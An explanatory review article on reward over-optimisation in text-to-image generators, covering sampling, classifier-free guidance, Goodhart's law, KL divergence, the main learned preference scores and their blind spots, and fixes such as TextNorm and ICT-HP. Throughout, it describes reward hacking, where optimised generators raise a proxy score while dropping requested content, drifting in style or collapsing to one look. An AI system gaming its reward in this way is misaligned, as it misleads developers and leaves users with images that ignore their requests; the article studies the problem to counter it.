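# Over-optimising text-to-image generators against learned preference scores, and whether proximity penalties keep images true to the prompt

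## Text-to-image generators, learned scores and Goodhart's law

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then adjust it, or steer individual runs, so that its pictures score higher on a reward model, a second network whose score is used as a proxy for human judgement. The pictures improve at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse or stop showing what the user asked for. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking in many papers.

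*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the prompt was "generate an image of a fly" and the reward model was Aesthetic Score, a network that rates how attractive a picture is. An existing method that adjusts the random numbers from which the generator starts reached a high score with a picture that had no fly in it. Aesthetic Score does not check the picture against the prompt, so the missing fly did not lower the score.

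### From noise to picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. In training, both kinds of network receive captions and real images mixed with random noise, and learn to estimate the clean image. The amount of noise ranges from slight to total. To make a new picture, a sampling program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times.

McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, set out the flow version. Let time t run from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished picture). The starting noise x₀ is an image of independent random numbers. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors c, the prompt embedding. Each step then computes

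xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) · v(xᵢ, tᵢ, c)

where v, the velocity, is the network's output. Because t falls from step to step, the update moves the noisy image towards the average of all the clean images that would be consistent with it and with the prompt. That average is a blur at first. As the noise recedes, fewer clean images remain consistent with what is there, and the estimate sharpens. McAllister and colleagues use 40 steps. Broad layout settles early and fine detail late.

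Without further randomness, the same weights, starting noise and embedding always give the same picture, so the starting noise already fixes much of the composition. Some samplers add fresh noise at each step, which makes every step a draw from a probability distribution, and several reinforcement learning methods depend on this. The prompt affects the picture only through c, and the sampler never checks the half-finished picture against the words to correct it.

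Left to itself, the procedure follows prompts rather loosely. When McAllister and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available generator, in this plain form, the pictures were varied but poor, and matched their prompts badly. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their network predicts the noise ε in a noisy image z, which serves the same purpose as predicting a velocity. At each step the sampler runs it twice, once with the condition c and once with an empty condition ∅, and combines the results:

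guided ε = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, ∅)

The same expression can be rearranged as ε(z, c) + w · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]. The bracketed term is the difference the prompt makes to the prediction, and the guidance strength w amplifies it. One network can make both predictions because the condition is sometimes randomly blanked out during training. In a text-to-image generator, ∅ is the embedding of an empty prompt, called the null-text embedding. Many papers call 1 + w the "guidance scale", so a scale of 1 means no guidance.

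Guidance shifts the output towards pictures from which the prompt would be easy to guess, but it reduces variety. In experiments by McAllister and colleagues, it greatly improved both picture quality and the match to the prompt, while making the pictures less diverse and giving them a simplified, high-contrast look.

Classifier guidance, the predecessor of classifier-free guidance, steered the sampler with the gradient of a separate image classifier. Ho and Salimans observed that this resembles an adversarial attack, a search for inputs that a classifier mislabels, and asked whether the method did well on classifier-based quality metrics simply for that reason. Classifier-free guidance removed this concern by doing without the classifier. Optimising against a reward model brings it back, since the sampler or the training run again follows a network's output and may be exploiting that network's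 errors.

### Why a network does the judging

Training on captioned images has the advantage that the data supervise everything at once. McAllister and colleagues point out that the training set determines a single best solution, and that training constantly pulls the generator towards it. But the training set contains many mediocre pictures. In the later stage of tuning, developers want better composition, more expressive light and closer attention to the request, but no formula defines these goals. McAllister and colleagues call them the "true reward" and note that nobody can optimise it directly. Developers can instead optimise the score from a reward model, but anything the score doesn't measure can then drift.

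Learned scores are used in place of human judges mainly because training needs so many comparisons. A training run in that paper lasts up to 1,000 rounds and compares 432 pairs of images in each, for a total of up to 432,000 pairs. One author labelled pairs live during training and got through 3,200 in about four hours. At that pace, the full run would take around 540 hours. The live labelling visibly improved the generator over 50 rounds, so people can judge images during training if the algorithm needs few comparisons. According to the paper, four hours would have been nowhere near enough for Flow-GRPO, the widely used method against which it compares its own.

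With a reward model, developers collect human judgements once and reuse them without limit. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained theirs on about five million votes in which people chose between two images. Many reward models are also differentiable, so developers can compute something human raters cannot supply, which is how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and use that gradient to raise the score. Human judgement is costly, and a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, adds that preferences are noisy and hard to observe.

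### The four places where optimisation acts

An image depends on the generator's weights, the starting noise, the embeddings and the wording of the prompt. Each of these can be changed to raise the score.

Changing the weights means retraining the generator, usually by reinforcement learning or by passing the reward model's gradient back through the sampling steps. The aim is to raise the average score over many prompts and noise samples. The retraining is done once, and every later user gets the altered generator, including whatever it lost in training.

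The other three leave the weights alone and work on one image at a time, which is why they are called test-time optimisation. The crudest way to optimise the starting noise, known as best-of-N, is to draw N different noises, generate a picture from each and keep the one with the highest score. A more forceful approach adjusts the noise along the reward gradient. Zhai and colleagues point out that this gradient search can reach rare high-scoring pictures that best-of-N would miss, because best-of-N can only find pictures the generator was fairly likely to produce anyway. They add that this extra reach also makes gradient search more likely to settle on pictures whose high scores are misleading.

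Embeddings are lists of continuous numbers, so the same gradient method applies to them. The optimiser can adjust the prompt embedding c or the null-text embedding. Adjusting the null-text embedding changes the reference point that guidance subtracts. Words are discrete and can't be changed in small steps, so a program has to propose rewrites of the prompt, generate pictures from them and keep the wording that scores best. Of the four, the wording is the only one whose result a user can read.

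### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The fly case is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. The British economist Charles Goodhart published the underlying idea in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, attributes the effect to optimisation amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want.

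Several mechanisms go under this one name, and they predict different things. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise. Picking the highest score then partly picks luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out: if quality and noise are both normally distributed, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

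points of true quality. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. This "regressional" form of Goodhart's law causes disappointment and nothing worse, because true quality goes on rising, only more slowly than the score. A picture without its fly needs some further explanation.

The most likely form of Goodhart's law here is the "extremal" one, in which optimisation moves outside the range where score and quality were correlated. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) apply this to image generators in *GARDO*. A learned reward is accurate only for images similar to those it was trained on, and optimisation soon leads the generator to produce other kinds. The reward model has to extrapolate scores for these, and the optimiser favours whichever images happen to score high.

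Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a formal definition. Let π₀ be the base generator, the model before any optimisation against a reward model. Let R be the true objective and S the target reward, the score under optimisation. Write J(π, R) for the average of R over what a generator π produces. S counts as a reasonable proxy if, among the base generator's own outputs, S and R correlate positively. Reward hacking has occurred when a generator π, optimised for S, gives

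J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

and S is "hackable" if this holds for a generator that is best by S. In words, the winner by the score does worse by the true objective than the model that nobody had optimised at all.

The correlation condition excludes cases such as maximising the exact opposite of R, which also leads to a low R but which no one would call hacking a proxy. The comparison with π₀ sets a threshold, so that a modest improvement does not count as failure. One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which average vehicle speed was the proxy for short commutes. The two go together in ordinary human driving, but the optimised policy parked cars across the on-ramps, so highway traffic sped up while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The paper reports checks in five settings, one of them a language model and none an image generator. In each, the correlation held for the base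 policy and broke down under optimisation. He et al. apply the same inequality to image generators.

The fly example fits Goodhart's law. When an unoptimised generator is prompted for a fly, most of its pictures presumably contain one, so the prettier picture is usually the better answer. Aesthetic Score is a fair proxy among those pictures, but not once the search can move to pictures without a fly.

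The definition gives no way to measure R, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as human votes, a held-out reward (a different score not used in the optimisation) or a larger reward model. Each of these has its own errors.

### Measuring how far a generator has moved

If scores fail far from the base generator, it helps to have a number for "far". The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For each picture x that the optimised generator π produces, take the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π₀. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

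KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over x drawn from π, of log [ π(x) / π₀(x) ]

The KL divergence is zero when π and π₀ are identical and grows as π favours pictures that π₀ would rarely make. It is not symmetric, so swapping π and π₀ generally gives a different number. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

Best-of-N sampling illustrates the scale because its divergence has a closed form, log N − (N − 1)/N. Keeping the best of 4 samples gives a divergence of about 0.6 nats, the best of 1,000 about 6, and the best of 60,000 about 10.

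Gao and colleagues used this distance to trace how over-optimisation sets in. They worked with language models and let a large reward model play the part of the human judge, because enough real labels would have cost too much. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and true reward counted from zero at the starting model, best-of-N followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

with constants α and β that depend on the reward model. They settled on this form using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. True reward climbs, peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting level at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. So there is a wide stretch in which optimisation has already gone too far but still beats doing nothing. "Over-optimisation" normally covers everything past the peak, while the inequality of Laidlaw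 and colleagues picks out only the region beyond α/β.

The general shape seems to carry over to images, though the constants do not. When Ban and colleagues optimised FLUX.2-dev, a recent open generator, directly against either of two preference rewards, that reward kept increasing while actual quality levelled off and then declined.

A small KL divergence from the base generator doesn't guarantee that pictures keep the content the prompt asked for. Suppose the base generator omits the fly from one picture in twenty, and an optimised version produces only those pictures, in their original proportions. Every picture now lacks the fly, yet the divergence is only log 20, or about 3 nats, roughly the same as for best-of-N sampling with N = 54. KL divergence reflects how improbable the new pictures were under the base generator, and their content affects it only through that probability.

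### Content, style and attractiveness

R covers at least three wishes of the person typing the prompt, and an image can satisfy one without satisfying the others. The user wants the requested content, such as the fly, the two dogs or the words on the shop sign. The user may also want a requested style, such as a cartoon or a woodcut. And most users would like a picture that most people would find attractive, whether or not the prompt mentions it.

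Prompt drift is the movement of a generator's output away from the content or style the prompt asks for. A dull picture with the right content and style has not drifted. The missing fly is an example of drift in content. Ban and colleagues report a clear case of drift in style, in which their optimised generator moved towards photorealism even when prompts explicitly asked for a cartoon.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction between instruction following and general preference, and observe that developers often overlook how the two may conflict. Experiments support the distinction. McAllister and colleagues trained a generator only on PickScore, a reward model of people's choices between images. The generator improved well on an independent measure of human preference but poorly on one of prompt alignment. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a benchmark of difficult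 prompts, similarly concludes that checklists written for each prompt are the best rewards for faithfulness, while models trained on human comparisons capture aesthetics better.

The line is not always clear, because prompts differ in how much they leave open. Ban and colleagues give the example of a request for a country road in an Impressionist style. A generator can add a woman or some flowers without going against that prompt. The same flowers would go against a request for a minimalist picture, even if it didn't explicitly forbid them.

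## What the reward models measure and what they miss

Six learned scores recur in experiments with text-to-image generators. CLIP similarity measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the LAION aesthetic predictor measures how attractive the picture is. The other four, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and HPSv3, were trained on people's choices between pictures. Each of these four combines content, style and attractiveness in a single number, so it's impossible to tell from a higher score which of them improved.

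### CLIP similarity and the aesthetic predictor

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. It consists of an encoder that turns a picture into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector of the same length. In training, CLIP received pictures from the internet with their captions and learned to work out which caption belonged to which picture. Matching pairs end up with vectors that point in similar directions. With t for the prompt's vector and v for the picture's, the CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them:

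CLIP(prompt, picture) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but real scores fall in a narrow band. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, measured averages between 0.31 and 0.37 across six generators. The training uses no human judgements of quality. Matching captions to pictures mostly requires recognising the subject, since captions in the same batch seldom differ only in a number or a preposition. This probably explains some of the errors described below.

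The aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's vector for a picture and outputs a rating. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open image datasets, introduced it to sort pictures by quality. It was trained on people's ratings of photographs and generated images. As in the fly example, the score does not depend on the prompt. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) found in *HPSv3* that the predictor is strongly biased towards oil paintings, and they retrained it on 20,000 newly annotated pictures before using it to filter photographs.

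### From votes to a score

The four preference models learned from comparisons. A person sees two pictures made from the same prompt and chooses one. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects such choices to scores. If pictures A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. For one comparison with winner w and loser l, the loss to minimise is

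L = −log P(w over l) = log(1 + exp(r_l − r_w))

Suppose the network scores the winner 1.2 and the loser 0.2. The predicted probability of the actual choice is then 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The gradient is also larger for the wrong ranking (0.73 against 0.27), so training corrects wrong rankings more strongly than it reinforces right ones.

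Some papers write the loss as a KL divergence between the vote and the predicted probabilities, but Ma and colleagues show that this gives the same formula. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave it unchanged. The loss therefore does not ensure that a score of 1.2 means the same thing for different prompts.

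### Four models of preference

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators to rank four to nine pictures for each of 8,878 prompts that real users had written. Their network builds on BLIP, a vision-language model whose text layers can attend to parts of the picture. CLIP instead encodes the text and the picture separately and combines the results only in a final dot product.

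PickScore is a large version of CLIP fine-tuned on volunteers' choices between pictures. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected these choices through a free web application, where people typed their own prompts, saw two pictures and chose one or declared a tie. For a tie, the training target is a probability of one half for each picture, which pulls the two scores together. PickScore multiplies the inner product of CLIP's text and image embeddings by a learned constant of about 100. On this scale, a one-point lead means a predicted preference of 73%. Some papers leave out the constant and report values near 0.2.

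Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built HPSv2, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, by fine-tuning the same kind of CLIP on rankings by paid annotators. User prompts tend to end in strings of style words. In one large collection, about 15% of prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as a plain sentence. HPSv2 scores lie close together. On prompts for photographs, the early diffusion model GLIDE averages 24.5, and the best generator in the paper's tests averages 28.0.

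Its successor, HPSv3, replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. Ma and colleagues added high-quality photographs to the training pictures and collected between 9 and 19 judgements per pair. HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each picture's score and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two score distributions, which reduces the effect of doubtful labels. This change to the loss matters much less than the larger network. On Ma and colleagues' own test set, a CLIP version trained under the same conditions predicted 63.5% of choices, while Qwen2-VL predicted 76.3% with the ordinary loss and 76.9% with the refined one.

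| Score | Input | Underlying network | Training data | Averages per generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | prompt and picture | CLIP | captioned pictures, no votes | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Aesthetic predictor | picture only | CLIP picture encoder | ratings of single pictures | 5.9 to 6.9 |
| ImageReward | prompt and picture | BLIP | about 137,000 ranked pairs | −1.2 to 0.3 |
| PickScore | prompt and picture | CLIP | about 584,000 choices | 20.4 to 22.0 |
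| HPSv2 | prompt and picture | CLIP | about 645,000 choices | 23 to 28 |
| HPSv3 | prompt and picture | Qwen2-VL | about 1.5 million pairs | −0.2 to 10.6 |

The averages for CLIP, the aesthetic predictor and PickScore are from Ba and colleagues, and the others are from the papers that introduced each score. The sets of generators and prompts differ, so the ranges only indicate scale.

### How a score that reads the prompt can favour pictures that ignore it

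When raters disagree, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability that a picture wins equals its share of the votes. If 60% of raters in the fly example choose a beautiful picture without a fly over a dull one with a fly, the best-fitting model scores the flyless picture higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. The model ranks the wrong picture first because it predicts the votes correctly.

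Wu and colleagues told their annotators to prefer a picture with clearly better looks and fewer defects, even if the other one fit the prompt better. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns. The first picture shows elf ears instead of horns, while the second is blurred and malformed, and the rules rank the first one higher. When two pictures looked about equally good, annotators were to give the prompt more weight. The HPSv3 guidelines include a similar instruction, "do not only consider the text and image correlation". Xu and colleagues had their annotators rate fidelity to the prompt separately, but ImageReward's loss uses only the overall ranking they gave afterwards.

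On Wu and colleagues' test set, the aesthetic predictor, which scores images without using the prompt, agreed with 76.8% of human choices. Two human annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, and HPSv2 reached 83.3%. The test pairs images from generators of very unequal quality, so appearance alone may often determine which image people prefer. On the Pick-a-Pic test set, where users judged images for their own prompts, the aesthetic predictor did no better than chance. Training PickScore on Pick-a-Pic should therefore have made it more sensitive to whether an image matches its prompt. Even so, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often chose more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes ones that were less faithful to the prompt.

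Both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, so the comparisons also rarely include a picture unrelated to the prompt, which is a failure that optimisation can produce. Kirstain and colleagues tried adding pictures made for other prompts to the loss as additional losers, expecting this to preserve CLIP's general abilities, but dropped the idea after accuracy on the test set fell from 70.5% to 65.2%. PickScore's ability to reject an off-topic picture therefore has to come mainly from CLIP's original training.

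Fine-tuning had even less effect on how HPSv2 encodes prompts. When Wu and colleagues froze the whole text encoder, accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, compared with 4.9 points when they froze the image encoder. Almost all of what HPSv2 gained from the votes can therefore be learned by changing the image encoder, with CLIP's text encoder left unchanged.

HPSv2 has a limited ability to represent what a prompt means. Its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and condenses them into one vector of 1,024 numbers. The model then compares this vector with the picture's vector using a single dot product. To distinguish "a dog chasing a cat" from "a cat chasing a dog", it needs text vectors that differ in a way the picture vector reflects. Numbers, relations and negation depend on how words combine, so a representation that mainly records which things a prompt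 mentions would handle them badly.

### TIA2, a test of fidelity alone

*Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that separates how well a picture matches its prompt from how good it looks, as far as possible. TIA2 (Text-Image Alignment Assessment) contains 550 prompts, each with 50 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open generator. Of the prompts, 150 specify one to six of some object, 300 combine two objects, as in "a cat and a dog", and 100 come from existing collections. Three annotators labelled each picture good or bad according to whether it matched the prompt, and considered image quality only where it affected the match. By majority vote, 42% of the pictures were labelled good.

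The researchers then checked whether reward models scored the good pictures above the bad ones. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen good picture outscores a randomly chosen bad one for the same prompt. An AUROC of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score | Collected prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
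| BLIP-2 similarity | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| TextNorm | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Kim and colleagues used BLIP-2, a later vision-language model, without preference training. TextNorm is their own method. ImageReward and PickScore beat the two plain similarity scores on every set, so preference votes carry information about fidelity. But part of PickScore's lead over CLIP may come from size, because this test used a much smaller version of CLIP than the one PickScore is built on.

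Every score except TextNorm did worst on the counting prompts. For some larger numbers, the scores did worse than guessing. ImageReward's AUROC was 0.14 for six airplanes and PickScore's was 0.18 for six chairs, so pictures with the wrong count usually scored higher than those with the right one. Each of these figures is noisy because it comes from only 50 pictures. The scores did better on average with two-object prompts but still made clear errors. In the paper's example for "a book and a teddy bear", all four existing scores were higher for a picture that people rejected than for one they accepted. Kim and colleagues did not test HPSv2 or prompts with negation, such as a request for a street without cars.

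### Over-optimisation and TextNorm

The same study tested what happens when images are optimised for each of these scores. In best-of-N sampling with N of 16, 64 and 256, the pictures selected by BLIP-2 got worse as N grew. BLIP-2 also had the lowest AUROC on both synthetic prompt sets. The other scores generally did better, although some of ImageReward's choices showed objects only partly in the frame, and some of CLIP's looked less realistic at large N. After fine-tuning, generators left out requested objects, added objects that weren't in the prompt, got numbers wrong and ignored relations. Kim and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation is worst with rewards that agree poorly with human judgement. Their evidence is mostly example pictures. They didn't measure how true quality changed with distance from the base generator, which Gao and colleagues did for language models.

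TextNorm is the remedy they propose. It scores the picture against the user's prompt and also against several contrasting prompts, similar in wording but different in meaning. For "two dogs", these might include "three dogs" and "three cats". Simple rules can produce them for such prompts, and a language model writes them for more complex ones. With p₀ for the user's prompt, p₁ to p_m for the contrasting ones and x for the picture, the new score is

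TextNorm(p₀, x) = exp(r(p₀, x)/τ) / [exp(r(p₀, x)/τ) + exp(r(p₁, x)/τ) + … + exp(r(p_m, x)/τ)]

where the temperature τ sets how sharply differences count. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is high only if the picture fits the user's prompt clearly better than it fits the alternatives.

Kim and colleagues list ImageReward scores for two pictures against the prompt "a deer and an orange" and four variants of it. The first picture scores 1.75 on the full prompt and less on every variant, the closest being "a deer-like orange" at 1.45. TextNorm, with τ set to 1 for illustration, gives this picture 0.36. The second picture scores 0.38 on the full prompt but 1.10 on "a deer", and TextNorm gives it 0.20, the same as if all five scores were equal. The second picture's ImageReward score on the full prompt is positive and does not by itself show that a simpler description fits better.

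Suppose that a score is the sum of a term for beauty, which depends only on the picture, and a term for how well the picture matches the prompt. The beauty term then appears in every exponential in TextNorm's formula and cancels exactly. To the extent that real reward models work like such a sum, TextNorm stops a pretty picture from compensating for a missing object, but it also removes any incentive to make pictures attractive.

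The fine-tuning results fit this account. Kim and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 by supervised training on its own highest-scoring pictures and by reinforcement learning, then had people compare the outputs. With supervised training, images from the model tuned with TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on fidelity as the alternatives, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, the more forceful method, the lead in fidelity was larger but image quality suffered. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they had adjusted TextNorm to labels that were mainly about fidelity. The cancellation may also have contributed.

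The contrasting prompts account for only part of the improvement. Averaged over the benchmark, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764. Normalising it against contrasting prompts from a language model raised this to 0.780, and adding a normalised ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Normalising against randomly chosen prompts lowered PickScore's AUROC to 0.641, so the method depends on choosing prompts that describe likely errors in the picture. The fine-tuning trials used only 30 prompts, all from the benchmark that the researchers had also used to lightly tune TextNorm's settings.

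### When added detail lowers the score

Kim and colleagues were concerned with scores that are too high for pictures with missing content. Ba and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which a picture that contains everything the prompt asks for loses points for containing more.

They divide the information in a picture into a part it shares with the prompt and a part it adds, such as texture, background and atmosphere. In their approximation, CLIP similarity behaves like

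shared / √(prompt × (shared + added))

where "prompt" is the information in the text. Take a prompt worth 10 units. A plain picture that conveys 9 of them and adds 6 gets 9/√(10 × 15), or 0.73. A richer one that conveys all 10 and adds 20 gets 10/√(10 × 30), or 0.58. The second picture is more faithful and scores lower. Ba and colleagues offer the formula as an approximation and do not derive it from how CLIP computes its vectors.

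To test the prediction, they had a language model add fitting detail to 800 prompts and ran both versions through six generators. The pictures from enriched prompts had lower average CLIP scores for all six. The average fell from 0.336 to 0.309 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, and from 0.333 to 0.326 for FLUX.1-dev, a much stronger generator. Scores from the aesthetic predictor, which doesn't use the prompt, rose every time. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scores also fell in every case, but HPSv2 usually fell by only a tenth of a point on its normal scale, so it is better described as insensitive to added detail than as penalising it.

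Ba and colleagues propose scoring a picture by how much of the prompt it contains, rather than by how similar the two are. Their ICT ("image-contained-text") score disregards anything else in the picture. Its training labels start from CLIP similarity divided by a threshold and capped at 1. If the threshold were 0.30, a picture with a CLIP score of 0.24 would get 0.8, and pictures with 0.30 and 0.36 would both get 1. A second score, HP, is based only on the picture and is trained to rank more refined pictures higher. The combined reward, ICT-HP, is the product of the two scores, so a beautiful picture with none of the requested content should score near zero.

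The training data weaken the case for these rewards. Each training example has a rejected and a preferred picture from Pick-a-Pic, plus a third that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made from an enriched prompt. The third always ranks first and gets full marks for content, although nobody voted on that ranking. Experts checked 1,000 items and found that 95% of the pictures met the requirements, but this tested compliance rather than the ranking. On the test data, ICT-HP always ranked the third picture above the other two, which suggests that it may have learned to recognise the newer generator's output. On the pairs that people had voted on, ICT-HP agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with 75% for PickScore.

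A smaller study gives better evidence that people like the richer pictures. Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with their rewards, and ten annotators compared the results for 300 prompts with those of the untuned generator. The version tuned for HP won 71% of comparisons, ICT-HP 67% and ICT alone 56%, so most of the appeal seems to come from HP, which ignores the prompt. Tuning with ICT-HP did not reduce fidelity on GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures for requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. The untuned generator scored 0.69, ICT-HP 0.70 and ICT 0.71, while tuning with PickScore lowered the result to 0.66.

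Developers sometimes add CLIP similarity to another reward to guard against prompt drift, but these findings show that this is less safe than it sounds. A falling CLIP score can mean that the fly has disappeared or that the picture has gained a detailed background. Rewarding every further increase in the score would also push the generator towards bare pictures. When Ba and colleagues used CLIP as the only reward, training collapsed and GenEval dropped to 0.13. They do not isolate the cause, so the collapse may reflect unstable training as much as CLIP's tendency to give detailed pictures lower scores.

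The cap in the ICT labels suggests a milder use of CLIP similarity, rewarding it only up to a threshold. This could penalise a picture that has lost its subject without penalising one that has gained a background. It would do little about errors that barely change the CLIP score. On TIA2's counting prompts, CLIP scored a correct picture above an incorrect one only 60% of the time, so a picture with four dogs instead of three could easily reach the threshold.

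## What happens to images when a score is pushed too far

Early in training, most changes that raise the score also improve the picture, so the reward model's errors do little damage. As these improvements run out, more of each further gain comes from exploiting the errors. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded this in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP similarity alone. They also tracked HPS (a common short name for HPSv2 and its update, HPS-v2.1) and the ICT and HP scores, which much the same team had proposed a year earlier. The table gives the change in each score from the untuned generator.

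| Training steps | CLIP (target) | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

For the first 200 steps, CLIP rose while the other scores barely fell. In the last 100 steps, CLIP gained only 0.7 percentage points, while HP lost 3.4. HPS scores span a narrow range, so even a 2.78% fall isn't negligible. ICT kept rising with CLIP, but it isn't an independent check because its training labels come from CLIP similarity.

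This run had no clear phase in which target and held-out scores improved together, but *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) gives an example of one. Its target was a reward model built from a diffusion network, its held-out reward was PickScore, and both scores rose over 150 training steps. In longer runs, the generator began to insert objects that didn't belong and to drift in style.

Gao and colleagues found a different curve for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N in their language-model experiments. With d again for the square root of the KL divergence, true reward followed

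R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

With reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. For best-of-N the factor is 4. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the same divergence can mean mild optimisation with one method and severe over-optimisation with the other. Larger reward models had a smaller β and could be optimised further before true reward fell. True reward peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

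### The damage in the pictures

The damage is easiest to see in colour and surface. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting as results of optimising PickScore or HPS. Different scores tend to cause different defects. In the images Ba and colleagues collected from failing runs, optimising for CLIP had produced pixelated textures and lost detail, HPS had produced oversaturated colour and vertical stripes, and HP had produced artefacts along edges. ICT did the least harm, with overly smooth transitions and a lack of depth.

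Other failures change what the picture shows. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1 with two common reinforcement learning methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The tuned generators could no longer draw some well-known characters, including Iron Man. They also failed to combine all the attributes in a prompt for an Indian goddess in a night-time anime style. In their survey, Wang and colleagues also report blank images, and huge text overlays from generators trained to render text.

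Bodies and objects can also come out malformed. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that produced duplicated limbs, impossible tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Such images may still contain everything the prompt names, so they can pass a test that only checks for the requested objects.

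### One style for every prompt

Chen and colleagues use the term "preference mode collapse" for a generator that converges on a narrow range of high-scoring pictures. To measure it, they built DivGenBench, a set of 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, art styles, layouts and photographic tones, 800 for each. The table shows what happened to FLUX.1-dev after training on HPS-v2.1. D²-Align is their own method. Lower numbers mean more variety on the face measure, and higher numbers mean more variety on the other three.

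| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Faces | Styles | Layouts | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest HPS but lost about three quarters of the style coverage. Because the prompts specified the attributes, the images became less faithful to the prompts as well as less varied. Both GRPO methods produced nearly identical faces for prompts describing different people, and failed to produce "low key" or "black and white" pictures when the prompts called for them.

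For a single prompt, the generator gets the highest average score by producing its top-scoring picture every time, because the objective doesn't reward variety. The top-scoring picture could still differ from prompt to prompt, so if images for different prompts share the same style, there must be another cause, such as a reward model that scores glossy or strongly coloured images higher largely regardless of the prompt.

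The training method can make this worse. GRPO generates a group of images for one prompt, subtracts the group's average from each image's score and usually divides by the spread. If the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place, dividing by the spread turns that difference into a full-sized training signal. Wang and colleagues identify this as one cause of over-optimisation.

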